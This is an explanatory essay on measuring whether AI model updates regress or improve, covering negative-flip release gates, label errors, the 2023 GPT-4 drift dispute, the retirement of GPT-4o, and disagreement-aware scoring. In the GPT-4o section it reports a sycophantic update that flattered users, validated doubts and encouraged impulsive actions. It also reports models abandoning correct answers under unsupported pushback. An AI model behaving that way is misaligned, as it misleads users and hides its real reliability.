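A release gate is a rule that a new version must satisfy before launch. One possible gate sets a maximum negative flip rate (NFR), which means that legitimate corrections count against the update along with regressions. The table applies a limit of 2.5% to the update from the earlier 1,000-pair example (A) and to a smaller improvement (B), again with 15% of the labels wrong:

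| Update | True gains | True losses | True net gain | Observed NFR | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 6.0 points | 2.9% | Blocked |
| B | 40 | 20 | 2.0 points | 2.3% | Released |

Both updates cause 20 real regressions. The gate blocks A because A improves on more pairs, and so on more of the mislabelled ones.

The developer could get A to pass the gate by undoing its 12 legitimate corrections, which would lower the NFR to 1.7%. This would make the model worse, reducing its true net gain from 6.0 to 4.8 points, but its apparent gain would rise from 4.2 to 5.4.

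A gate that allows no negative flips is even worse. Suppose the first model agrees with 60 of the 150 wrong labels. Every later version must then agree with all 60, so its true error rate can never fall below 6%. If one of those versions matches another wrong label, all versions after it must match that one too. If the gate instead allows 1% negative flips per release, a developer with a perfect model would still need at least six releases to introduce all 60 corrections.

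A better gate would count only the regressions that blind reviewers confirm after they examine flips in both directions. If the reviewers made no errors, A and B would each have 20 confirmed regressions and both would pass, so the developer could choose A for its larger gain.

### Training towards the old model

Developers can also reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues wanted to do this partly because any regression can break software that relies on a model's output, which they say is why companies update their models only sporadically. Their method, positive-congruent training, adds a second term to the usual loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

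loss = label loss + (α + β × m) × distance between new and old outputs

The label loss is small when the new model gives the label a high probability. The value of m is 1 if the old model's answer matched the label and 0 if it didn't. So α sets how strongly training pulls the new model towards the old one on every example, and β strengthens that pull where the old model's answer matched the label.

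Yan and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the examples the old model got right, without using its outputs as a target. This lowered the NFR on ImageNet only to 5.72%, compared with 2.35% for the full method.

Xie and colleagues started from something much closer to a release gate. They wrote the update as a constrained problem, which is to minimise the label loss subject to

NFR = 0

on a chosen set of examples. They then relaxed this to an NFR no greater than some constant. Even the relaxed constraint is hard to train with, because the NFR changes only when an answer flips and so gives the training process no gradual slope to follow. They replaced it with a penalty:

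loss = label loss + α × KL(old, new)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old model's. Xie and colleagues applied the penalty only to examples on which the model in training was currently making a negative flip. When they updated BERT, an early language model, to a larger version, this method reduced the average negative flip rate (NFR) on seven tasks from 4.57% to 2.91%.

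Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to larger language models in *MUSCLE*. They first fine-tune the new model for a task in the ordinary way, then train it further while checking each token (a word or part of a word) it predicts against the training text. Training pulls the model towards the old model where its prediction is wrong, and towards the ordinary fine-tuned version where its prediction is right.

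Suppose the fence pair is in the training data, and the model is an LLM judge that answers with a single letter. The old judge gives the refusal an 80% chance of being better. The updated judge gives it 30%, so it ranks the template higher.

| Method | Effect on the updated judge |
|---|---|
| Label loss alone | Pulls it towards 100% for the refusal |
| Yan and colleagues | Adds a pull towards 80%, with extra weight because the old judge matched the label |
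| Xie and colleagues | Adds a pull towards 80% until the judge prefers the refusal again |
| MUSCLE | Pulls it towards 80% while it prefers the template, and back towards 30% once it prefers the refusal |

In Xie and colleagues' version with α = 1, the label loss is −ln 0.3 = 1.20 and the penalty is 0.53, which total 1.74 when added before rounding. If the judge returns to its old 80%, the total falls to 0.22. MUSCLE would tend to leave the judge near 50%, with little preference between two responses it had ranked correctly, although ordinary fine-tuning might already have taught it the wrong label.

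The result is different if the old judge preferred the template. Its answer then didn't match the label, so Yan and colleagues' method gives that answer no extra weight, and Xie and colleagues' penalty never applies because there is no negative flip to prevent. Both methods therefore preserve the old model's mistakes when the label is wrong in the same way, but give little or no protection to a good answer that differs from the label. MUSCLE does better here. If the new judge chooses the template, its answer still doesn't match the label, so training pulls it towards the old judge, which also chose the template.

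### What MUSCLE changed

Echterhoff and colleagues tested MUSCLE on updates to several small open models. These are some of their results on HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and GSM8K (school mathematics):

| Update and test | NFR, ordinary update | NFR with MUSCLE | Accuracy, ordinary update | Accuracy with MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, HellaSwag | 10.27% | 6.10% | 72.91% | 79.53% |
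| Llama 1 to Llama 2, PIQA | 11.59% | 7.62% | 74.76% | 79.27% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, HellaSwag | 3.09% | 3.33% | 78.02% | 77.86% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, GSM8K | 5.88% | 4.17% | 48.18% | 50.68% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, GSM8K | 2.01% | 1.97% | 30.02% | 26.99% |

The method helped most when the old and new models were about equally accurate. Some of the improvement comes from higher overall accuracy, since a model that makes fewer errors also tends to make fewer new ones. On HellaSwag, the share of Llama 2's errors that Llama 1 had not made fell from 38% to 30%, a smaller relative drop than the 41% drop in NFR. In the last row, the old model could solve only 3.4% of the problems, and learning from it lowered accuracy by three points with almost no reduction in flips.

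All these figures count flips against the stored labels, so they can't show whether MUSCLE suppressed any legitimate corrections. Echterhoff and colleagues mention that the method might pass on the old model's biases, but they did not investigate this. Researchers could test it by reversing some training labels, training the old model on them, and counting how many of those mistakes the new model keeps with and without MUSCLE.

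Combining several models also reduces negative flips, without copying the old model. When Yan and colleagues replaced both the old and the new classifier with averages of several networks, the NFR fell to 1.70%. Averaging mainly removes flips that depend on the random start of training, so an improvement that all the networks had learned should remain. The drawback is that every network has to run on every input.

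### Do models learn the wrong labels?

A penalty for leaving the old model can preserve only those mistakes that the old model has learned. Philippov and colleagues tested how much wrong training labels matter with SemCor, the standard training collection for systems that identify word senses. GPT-5.5 relabelled all 226,036 examples and disagreed with the existing label on 21.3% of them. The team then retrained three older systems on the new labels and changed nothing else. These are the results for one of them, ConSeC:

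| Test labels | Trained on old labels | Trained on new labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2017) | 81.62% | 84.06% | 2.4 points |
| First correction (2022) | 82.25% | 87.57% | 5.3 points |
| lexEN (2026) | 83.30% | 90.72% | 7.4 points |

A developer who tested only on the original labels would have seen a third of the gain that appears on lexEN. Some of that difference comes from the original test having more items than the other two, rather than from label errors. The lexEN result may also be too favourable, since GPT-5.5 relabelled the training data and helped choose which test labels the lexicographers reviewed. But all three systems also improved on the 2017 labels, which GPT-5.5 had no part in.

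Accuracy rose by 11.7 to 17.6 points on words used in a less common sense, but fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points on words used in their most common sense. Philippov and colleagues conclude that the most common sense appeared too often in the old labels, and that the systems had learned this bias.

Some evidence suggests that reward models have the same problem. Land and Bikel measured how often models agreed with the preference labels that their method had flagged as probably wrong. One reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of them, compared with 38% for its peers. If 5% of a test's labels were like this, the difference would raise the model's score by two points relative to its peers. If the labels really are wrong, replacing this model with a typical peer would produce at least 40 negative flips for every 100 such labels, and all of those flips would be legitimate corrections.

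Land and Bikel suggest two explanations. The model may have seen some of the test pairs during training (contamination), since many of its 40 million training pairs came from public datasets related to the benchmarks. Or its developers may have selected data and model versions that did well on these particular benchmarks (over-optimisation). A model could also follow the same rule of thumb as a benchmark, such as preferring refusals. The training data isn't public, so Land and Bikel couldn't tell which explanation was right, and they treat high agreement as a reason to investigate rather than proof. The other reward models they tested showed no general tendency to agree with bad labels.

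Philippov and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that leading language models had not memorised the old word-sense labels. A model that had memorised them should lose points when the labels change, but GPT-5.5 gained far more items than it lost, and Claude Fable 5 gained 177 and lost 17.

For GPT-5.5, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a wrong label that its variants had memorised would probably never have reached the lexicographers. The result for Claude Fable 5 is more convincing because that model had no role in choosing the items, but it doesn't cover wrong labels that GPT-5.5 accepted. Philippov and colleagues describe the check as evidence rather than proof. It would be much stronger if the lexicographers reviewed a random sample of labels.

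### Errors that spread to new tests

Fixing a wrong label in one test doesn't fix the copies in others. Land and Bikel traced one error through three benchmarks, beginning with a valid problem in SciBench, a collection of university science questions. A hawk flying at a height of 180 metres drops its prey, which falls along a curve, and the question asks how far the prey travels. The answer is 209.1 metres.

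MMLU-Pro turned this into a multiple-choice question with ten options, using a language model to write the wrong ones. The correct distance was among the options, but the answer key gave 198.7 metres. JudgeBench, a test for LLM judges, then used the MMLU-Pro key to label a pair of GPT-4o responses. One response gave 198.7 metres and the other 202.7. The label favours the first because it matches the key, although both are wrong and the second is closer to the correct distance.

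Correcting the MMLU-Pro answer key now would still leave a bad item in JudgeBench. Reversing the item's label wouldn't help much either, because neither response is correct. Removing the pair is probably the best repair.

Copying can also turn a reasonable label into a disputed one. The original MMLU had a question about the most common way a virus kills a cell, and the answer key was apoptosis, a form of programmed cell death. That was defensible among the four original options. MMLU-Pro added an option in which the virus replicates until the cell bursts, which Land and Bikel say experts cite just as often. JudgeBench includes a pair of responses, one giving each answer, and labels the bursting answer wrong.

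RM-Bench can turn one labeling error into nine. It includes each response in three styles and pairs every version of the better response with every version of the worse one, so if the original label is wrong, all nine pairs can be mislabeled. A new reward model that corrects this single mistake could then get nine negative flips, and McNemar's test would treat them as independent and give a p-value of 0.004. Testers should therefore count pairs from the same source as a group. Storing the origin of every label would also help anyone who corrects the original find the copies.

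### When an old answer is worth keeping

There is a good case for stability even when the old answers are worse, because people who work with a system learn where it fails and adjust to it. An update that makes the system more accurate can therefore make the person and the system less accurate together. Echterhoff and colleagues cite 2019 research by Bansal and colleagues on these "mental models" of AI systems. Echterhoff and colleagues would even count a change from one wrong answer to another against an update, because users may have learned to cope with the first.

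A lawyer might use an assistant to summarise 60 routine contract clauses and 40 unusual ones. The old version gets 57 of the routine clauses right but only 20 of the unusual ones. The lawyer has learned to accept the routine summaries and check every unusual one, and so misses three errors. A new version gets 54 routine and 36 unusual clauses right. Overall accuracy rises from 77% to 90%, but if the lawyer keeps the same habits, they now miss six errors.

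In this example, the harm comes from the new errors on routine clauses, which are real regressions, and not from the corrections on unusual clauses. But a correction is harmful when someone has built a workaround that depends on the error. If the old assistant always gave contract deadlines one day early and the lawyer's calendar software adds a day, a corrected assistant will make the lawyer late.

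Echterhoff and colleagues measured changes in models' answers, not how users coped with them, so their results don't show how much difficulty those changes cause. The difficulty also tends to shrink as people adapt, whereas a mistake that developers train into each new version can last indefinitely.

Some uses justify keeping an old answer for a while. A company with software like the lawyer's calendar needs time to update it. Researchers who use an LLM judge in a long study should keep the same judge until the end, or rescore everything if they switch, because otherwise they can't tell a change in their subject from a change in the judge. On contested pairs, where neither response is clearly better, avoiding disruption is a reasonable tie-breaker.

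It is much harder to justify keeping an answer that could injure someone, such as advice to try driving after a few drinks. Workarounds aren't a good reason to keep factual errors in a general assistant either, since most people won't know that the answer needs correcting. Someone who wants a legal notice about a fence has probably never asked for one before and has no habits to protect. A better benchmark score is no reason to keep the refusal, because the user gains nothing when a model's output matches a wrong label.

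When customers need stability, developers can keep the old version available to them instead of training its mistakes into the new one. They can also measure stability directly by comparing the new outputs with the old ones, without using the labels. The team would then have to decide openly to keep an old answer for its users, and could not mistake that decision for preventing a regression.

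## Two public disputes over whether ChatGPT got worse

ChatGPT users have twice argued in public about whether an update made it worse. The 2023 dispute was about arithmetic and code, where anyone can check the answers. The dispute that began in 2025 was about flattery and warmth, and people differ in how much of either they want.

### Prime numbers and runnable code

By the summer of 2023, many keen users were convinced that GPT-4 had declined since its release, although OpenAI denied having degraded it. In July, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, published figures that seemed to prove the users right. They had put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and of GPT-3.5, an older model. The third row comes from a revised version of the paper:

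| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 questions about prime numbers, answered correctly | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| 50 easy programming problems, code accepted as written | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| The same code with any extra text removed | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| 100 sensitive questions, answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |

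Each arithmetic prompt contained a question about whether a number, such as 17077, is prime and an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's March version wrote out its steps, using 821 characters on average, while the June version mostly just answered "No".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton replied in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They noticed that all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They then tested the models on 500 composite numbers of similar size, leaving out any with a factor below 30 so that the models couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. GPT-4's March version called almost every number prime, while its June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Even when the March GPT-4 wrote out its steps, it listed the divisors to try and then wrote that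 none of them worked, without doing the divisions.

A change in a model's default guess can therefore look like a collapse in its ability. Suppose each version of GPT-4 answers "prime" equally often whether or not the number is prime:

| | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on 500 primes | 488 | 12 |
| Correct on 500 composites | 12 | 488 |
| Correct on all 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

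The primes-only test records at least 476 negative flips, and a composites-only test would record at least 476 positive ones. Every reference label is correct in both tests, so checking the labels wouldn't reveal the problem.

Chen and colleagues added 500 composites in their revised version, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that always answers "no" would score 50% on that test, so the June version was barely distinguishing primes from composites. The March version did better than guessing, and if it still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have recognised about 70% of the composites. That share is probably higher than in Narayanan and Kapoor's test because they had removed the easy composites, such as even numbers.

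Formatting caused most of the decline in coding. GPT-4's June version put its code inside marks that chat windows use for display, and the website that judged the code couldn't run it with those marks. When Chen and colleagues removed them, the March version solved 26 of the 50 problems and the June version solved 35, though 50 problems are too few to be sure that the model had improved. The prompt had asked for "the code only", so adding the marks was a real regression for anyone whose software ran the output directly, but it made little difference to people reading the code in a chat window.

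Formatting also made the March version look worse on one test. When GPT-4 answered questions through a program that searched Wikipedia, its score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in the later version. In one example, the March version had found the right answer, but the program rejected it because it was in the wrong format.

Part of the original claim held up. The models' behaviour had changed by much more than run-to-run variation could explain. GPT-3.5 changed its answer on 27% of opinion survey questions between March and June, compared with 2.8% and 7.0% when Chen and colleagues ran each version twice. GPT-4 had also become worse at following some instructions. In another arithmetic test, its accuracy rose from 27.0% to 32.0% without an instruction to reason step by step, but fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with one. The instruction had helped a lot in March but made little difference in June.

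Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any abilities, which they distinguish from how it behaves when given a particular prompt. But they agreed that a change in behaviour can hurt users just as much, by breaking prompts and software that used to work. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were getting better or worse.

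Some of the changes can't be checked against a right answer. GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6% of the survey questions in March but only 22.1% in June. In one June example, it objected that an AI has no personal opinions. Some people would call that change a correction, and others an evasion.

### The update that users liked

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 raised this problem on a much larger scale. The company began the rollout on 24 April and completed it the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* said that the model was now "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". The evidence available before the launch mostly favoured it:

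| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users, covering ratings, side-by-side choices and usage | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Test for sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement | None in the launch process |

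When users' approval conflicted with testers' impressions, OpenAI went with the users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides complimenting users, the updated model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

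User ratings influenced both the training and the decision to launch. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Someone who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan may have read the answer carefully and liked it, so these ratings weren't necessarily annotation errors. But the rating records what the person thought at that moment, and they may feel differently if they lose their savings on the plan. In its first post about the withdrawal, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

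OpenAI was also enforcing an existing rule, which is a good answer to the suspicion that a developer can invent a new standard to justify whatever it wants to do. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but its tests had failed to cover it. OpenAI's two posts don't measure how much more sycophantic the model had become, so outsiders can't tell how many answers got worse or whether some got better.

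### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes release notes saying that old GPT-4o conversations would open in GPT-5. Many users were furious, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. In the same post, which Willison reproduces, Altman said that a fault in the system that chooses between models had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" on launch day. Some of the first complaints may therefore have been about this fault rather than the new model.

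GPT-4o first came back as an option that Plus subscribers had to turn on in settings, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT's Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. On 12 August it returned to the standard menu for all paying users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company removed it again.

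*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some people objected mainly to losing the choice of model. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag, so these percentages don't measure how common these views were among users in general.

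Other complaints were about ability. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who found GPT-4o sharp at critiquing fiction but said GPT-5 responded as if it had read a story when it clearly hadn't. If this happened, almost anyone would call it a regression.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. Business and education customers could keep using it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers can still use two versions through the company's programming interface, but OpenAI plans to shut those versions down on 14 January 2027.

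The Chinese technology site QbitAI (量子位) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the campaign was still going in October 2026. One supporter proposed that OpenAI release the retired model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others could run it.

### Flattery, warmth and what users lost

A less flattering answer is a correction by the standard OpenAI applied in April 2025, even if the user likes it less. On this view, the protests can't show that GPT-5 was worse, because users' approval had misled the company in April. Altman also said that people's attachment to particular models made him uneasy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*.

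The users argue that they lost something other than flattery. Someone whose father has just died may want a warm reply without wanting the model to agree with everything they say. A writer may have spent months learning how to get useful criticism from GPT-4o. The protesters weren't asking for the update that OpenAI had withdrawn. OpenAI had replaced it with an earlier version it described as more balanced. GPT-4o may still have flattered people more than GPT-5 did, but OpenAI's account gives no reason to dismiss everything users missed about it as sycophancy.

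OpenAI partly accepted this. It said feedback about GPT-4o's warmth and its help with creative work had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. On 22 January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational, and 19 days later it made the model's responses "more measured and grounded". A test that stored people's preferences about tone could easily have scored one of these changes as progress and the other as a regression.

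The company justified the retirement partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. On a service as large as ChatGPT, that is probably hundreds of thousands of people. The figure also understates demand, because free users hadn't been able to choose GPT-4o since August. Most people were using other models, though many may simply have kept the default.

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the claim that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini five times each through 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. An LLM judge scored every reply from 1 to 10:

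| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy across the three models was not statistically significant (p = 0.115), but the other two differences were. In a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for recognising the crisis in its early replies, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. However, when the user was having panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored about two points lower than GPT-4o on the safety of its advice. If these scores are right, the newer model was better in one respect and worse in another.

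The study is weaker evidence against the users' claim about warmth. All the models were instructed to be warm, which could hide a difference in how they behave by default. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than the GPT-5 model that replaced GPT-4o for most conversations, and the Keemans used their own commercial tool as the judge. Even if all these results are correct, GPT-5 could still be colder in ordinary use.

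### Resisting pressure and ignoring evidence

Training a model to be less sycophantic can cause a regression that has nothing to do with tone. A sycophantic model gives up a correct answer because the user objects, but a good model should change a wrong answer when the user offers evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the two behaviours separately:

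unsupported yielding = share of correct first answers that become wrong after the user objects without evidence

rational updating = share of wrong first answers that become correct after the user supplies evidence

In one example, a model correctly names Brendan Canty's occupation as musician, then changes its answer to poet when the user asks whether it is sure. In another, the model wrongly attributes a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, then corrects itself after reading a note about Max Bruch.

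To reduce yielding, the team trained four small open models on preference pairs in which the better response keeps a correct answer under pressure. That preference is reasonable, but the training sometimes had the harmful side effect of reducing rational updating. On a set of fact-checking questions, it reduced Llama 3.1's yielding by 32.9 percentage points and its rational updating by 53.7 points. When the user presented the same evidence as their own view, updating fell by 48.9 points.

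Llama 3.1 did not show this side effect on questions about obscure people and things, where the same training reduced its yielding by 41.9 points and slightly increased its updating. Across all models and question sets, the training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, but in nine of those 12 at least one measure of updating got worse, sometimes by only a point or two. Training on both goals together removed the problem for Llama 3.1 on the fact-checking questions, but in seven of the 16 cases the models still failed to improve on both.

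This may be partly because models use many of the same neurons for both behaviours. Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behaviour on one question set. Depending on the model, 32 to 45 neurons were in both groups.

An update can therefore contain both a legitimate correction and a regression, and the mix of test items can determine which one the tester sees. Suppose a test has 100 conversations in which the user objects without evidence and 100 in which the user supplies it. Based on Llama 3.1's results on the fact-checking questions, the update would gain about 33 correct answers in the first group and lose about 54 in the second, lowering overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points. If the user objected without evidence in more than 62% of the conversations, the same update would look like an improvement.

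Nobody has shown that OpenAI's efforts against sycophancy had this effect on ChatGPT. Ma and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o or GPT-5, larger models may separate the two behaviours better, and the evidence in the study always supported the right answer, unlike much of what users say. The result still matters for the sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised to add to its launch process after April 2025. If those tests include only users who are wrong, a model can pass by never changing its answer, just as a model could pass the 2023 arithmetic test by calling every number prime.

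## Reporting a change when no single label is right

In the GPT-4o dispute, some people wanted warmth and others wanted plainer answers. A test that stores one label per prompt has to count one of these preferences as a mistake. A tester who has several people's judgments of each pair can instead score each response by the share of people who prefer it. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A, and a new version switches from A to B. The model's expected agreement with a randomly chosen rater falls from 0.6 to 0.4. With a majority label, the score falls from 1 to 0, the same drop as if every rater had preferred A.

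### Scoring against a spread of opinion

Expected agreement keeps small losses small, but a model still scores highest by always choosing the majority's preferred response. On 100 pairs that each divide people 60 to 40, doing so gives 60 expected agreements, while choosing the popular response on 60 pairs and the other response on the remaining 40 gives only 52. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes a similar problem in training, where a method can allow for diverse preferences and still reduce several acceptable answers to a single target.

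A reward model gives a probability as well as a choice, so a tester can check how closely that probability matches the split among people. If p is the model's probability that A is better and s is the share of people who prefer A, the Manhattan distance between the two is

|p − s| + |(1 − p) − (1 − s)| = 2|p − s|.

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, the old reward model gives A a 90% chance of being better, and the new one gives it 45%. Measured against the majority label, the change is a negative flip. But the distance between the model's probabilities and the human split falls from 0.6 to 0.3, because the old model's 90% was far too high for an answer that 40% of people reject.

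Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, used Manhattan distance to score a contest for systems that learn from disagreement. With this distance, a perfect match always scores zero. Earlier contests in the series used cross-entropy, a common training loss, which gives a perfect prediction of a 60–40 split a worse score (0.67) than a prediction of 90% for a response that everyone prefers (0.11). For graded labels, the 2025 contest used Wasserstein distance, which counts confusing "slightly better" with "much better" as a smaller error than confusing it with "much worse".

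The choice of score can change which system wins. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) describes a 2023 contest, EXIST, in which six people judged whether each tweet was sexist. The team that ranked first when scored against the majority labels ranked between 14th and 16th when scored against the full spread of votes.

### What a vote share leaves out

A vote share doesn't show why people voted that way. Suppose ten people compare two answers about a medicine. Nine prefer the one with the clearer layout, but the tenth, a pharmacist, prefers the other because the first recommends a dangerous combination of drugs. If an update switches the model from the first answer to the safe one, expected agreement falls from 0.9 to 0.1. A majority label would also count this correction as a regression, but the vote share can make the mistake look like a careful measurement of public opinion.

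Vote shares also include annotators' mistakes. The LeWiDi contest included the VariErr dataset, whose annotators later took back some of their own labels. The contest used only the first round of labels, so a system could earn credit for predicting a label that the annotator no longer accepted.

The way testers ask the question matters as well. If raters must pick one response, a 60–40 split can come from very different opinions:

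| Ten raters | Accept only A | Accept only B | Accept both | Forced choice | Accept A | Accept B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly divided | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 to 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Mostly indifferent | 3 | 1 | 6 (three pick each) | 6 to 4 | 9 | 7 |

In the second group, a switch from A to B still leaves seven of the ten people with an answer they accept. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, recommend asking raters to mark every reasonable option. The final version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tests nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with the fuller ratings.

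### Reward models that predict disagreement

Most stored pairs have only one label, so there is no spread to score against. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict it. Their reward models give each response a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, which is larger when people are likely to disagree about the response. If the two scores are independent, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

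where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If A's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, 92% of people should prefer A. If both are 2, only 64% should.

Zhang and colleagues trained these models on every annotator's judgment, including ties and the strength of each preference. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a model to predict how often people would give each rating from 1 to 5. They then measured accuracy against all the annotators' labels, and how well each model could pick out the pairs that strongly divided people:

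| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Share of each rating | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which people agree. Guessing would score 0.5, and the standard models scored slightly below that. The new models did better and lost little or no accuracy, but they would still put more than a third of such comparisons in the wrong order.

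A model that learns only from binary choices also can't determine the scale of its means and standard deviations. Multiplying them all by ten leaves the predicted choices the same, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. (Zhang and colleagues' models have a fixed scale because their labels separate slight preferences from strong ones.) The remedy is to record whether each response passes a low and a high standard of quality, which gives two equations for its mean and standard deviation.

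In one of Fang and colleagues' experiments, a language model supplied these extra labels for MultiPref. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 71.7% to 80.4%, but accuracy on a test of human preferences from Chatbot Arena fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. The reward model may therefore have learned some of the language model's own preferences from the extra labels.

A normal distribution has only one peak, so it fits ratings poorly when people either love a response or hate it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that can predict several peaks. The model predicted more than one peak for 63% of the HelpSteer2 responses that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of the responses whose ratings differed by at most one point. Several predicted peaks are therefore weak evidence that people really disagree.

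The same model's uncertainty is more useful for deciding what people should check. When the team set aside the 30% of helpfulness comparisons about which the model was least certain, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. A developer could send the uncertain pairs to extra reviewers but shouldn't use the model alone to declare a flip contested. Research on another task supports this caution. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained classifiers on the spread of votes about sexist comments. The classifiers matched annotators better on disputed comments and worse on unanimous ones, but they couldn't reliably tell which comments were disputed.

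### Taking divisive prompts out of a test

Zhang and colleagues used their model of ratings to search WildBench, a test in which an LLM judge scores answers to real users' prompts. For each prompt, they took answers from five leading models and estimated the probability that one person would rate an answer 1 and another would rate it 5. They averaged the five probabilities for each prompt and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages, about 5% of the test.

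On 21 of the 50 prompts, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the complying answer. Another eight prompts were unclear about what the user wanted. On six of these, a model asked for clarification instead of answering, and it lost on five. Zhang and colleagues conclude that testing on such prompts unfairly penalizes developers who have chosen a consistent policy, such as refusing whenever some users would want a refusal. They recommend that general tests of ability use only prompts on which people largely agree.

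Removing the prompts stops the judge from settling disputes by its own preferences, but, like deleting disputed pairs, it means the test can't detect changes on those subjects. It is better to move the prompts to a separate test and report that result next to the main one. If the developer has a policy for such prompts, the separate test can check whether the model follows it. For example, if the policy is to ask for clarification, someone can verify that the model asked without deciding whether most people would have liked the question.

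### Whose agreement counts

A 60–40 split can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose half the raters are beginners and half are experts, and 80% of the beginners but only 40% of the experts prefer A. If the model switches from A to B, overall agreement falls by 20 points, but it falls by 60 points among beginners and rises by 20 among experts. A developer of a tutoring product for beginners should care much more about the 60-point drop.

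Two systems with similar overall scores can make very different mistakes. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with smaller models trained specifically to detect sexism in Arabic comments. The models' scores against the majority labels were fairly close, but GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged many comments about gender, such as religious advice on modesty, while the smaller models missed implicit sexism. A website that replaced one with the other might see little change in its score but get complaints from different users.

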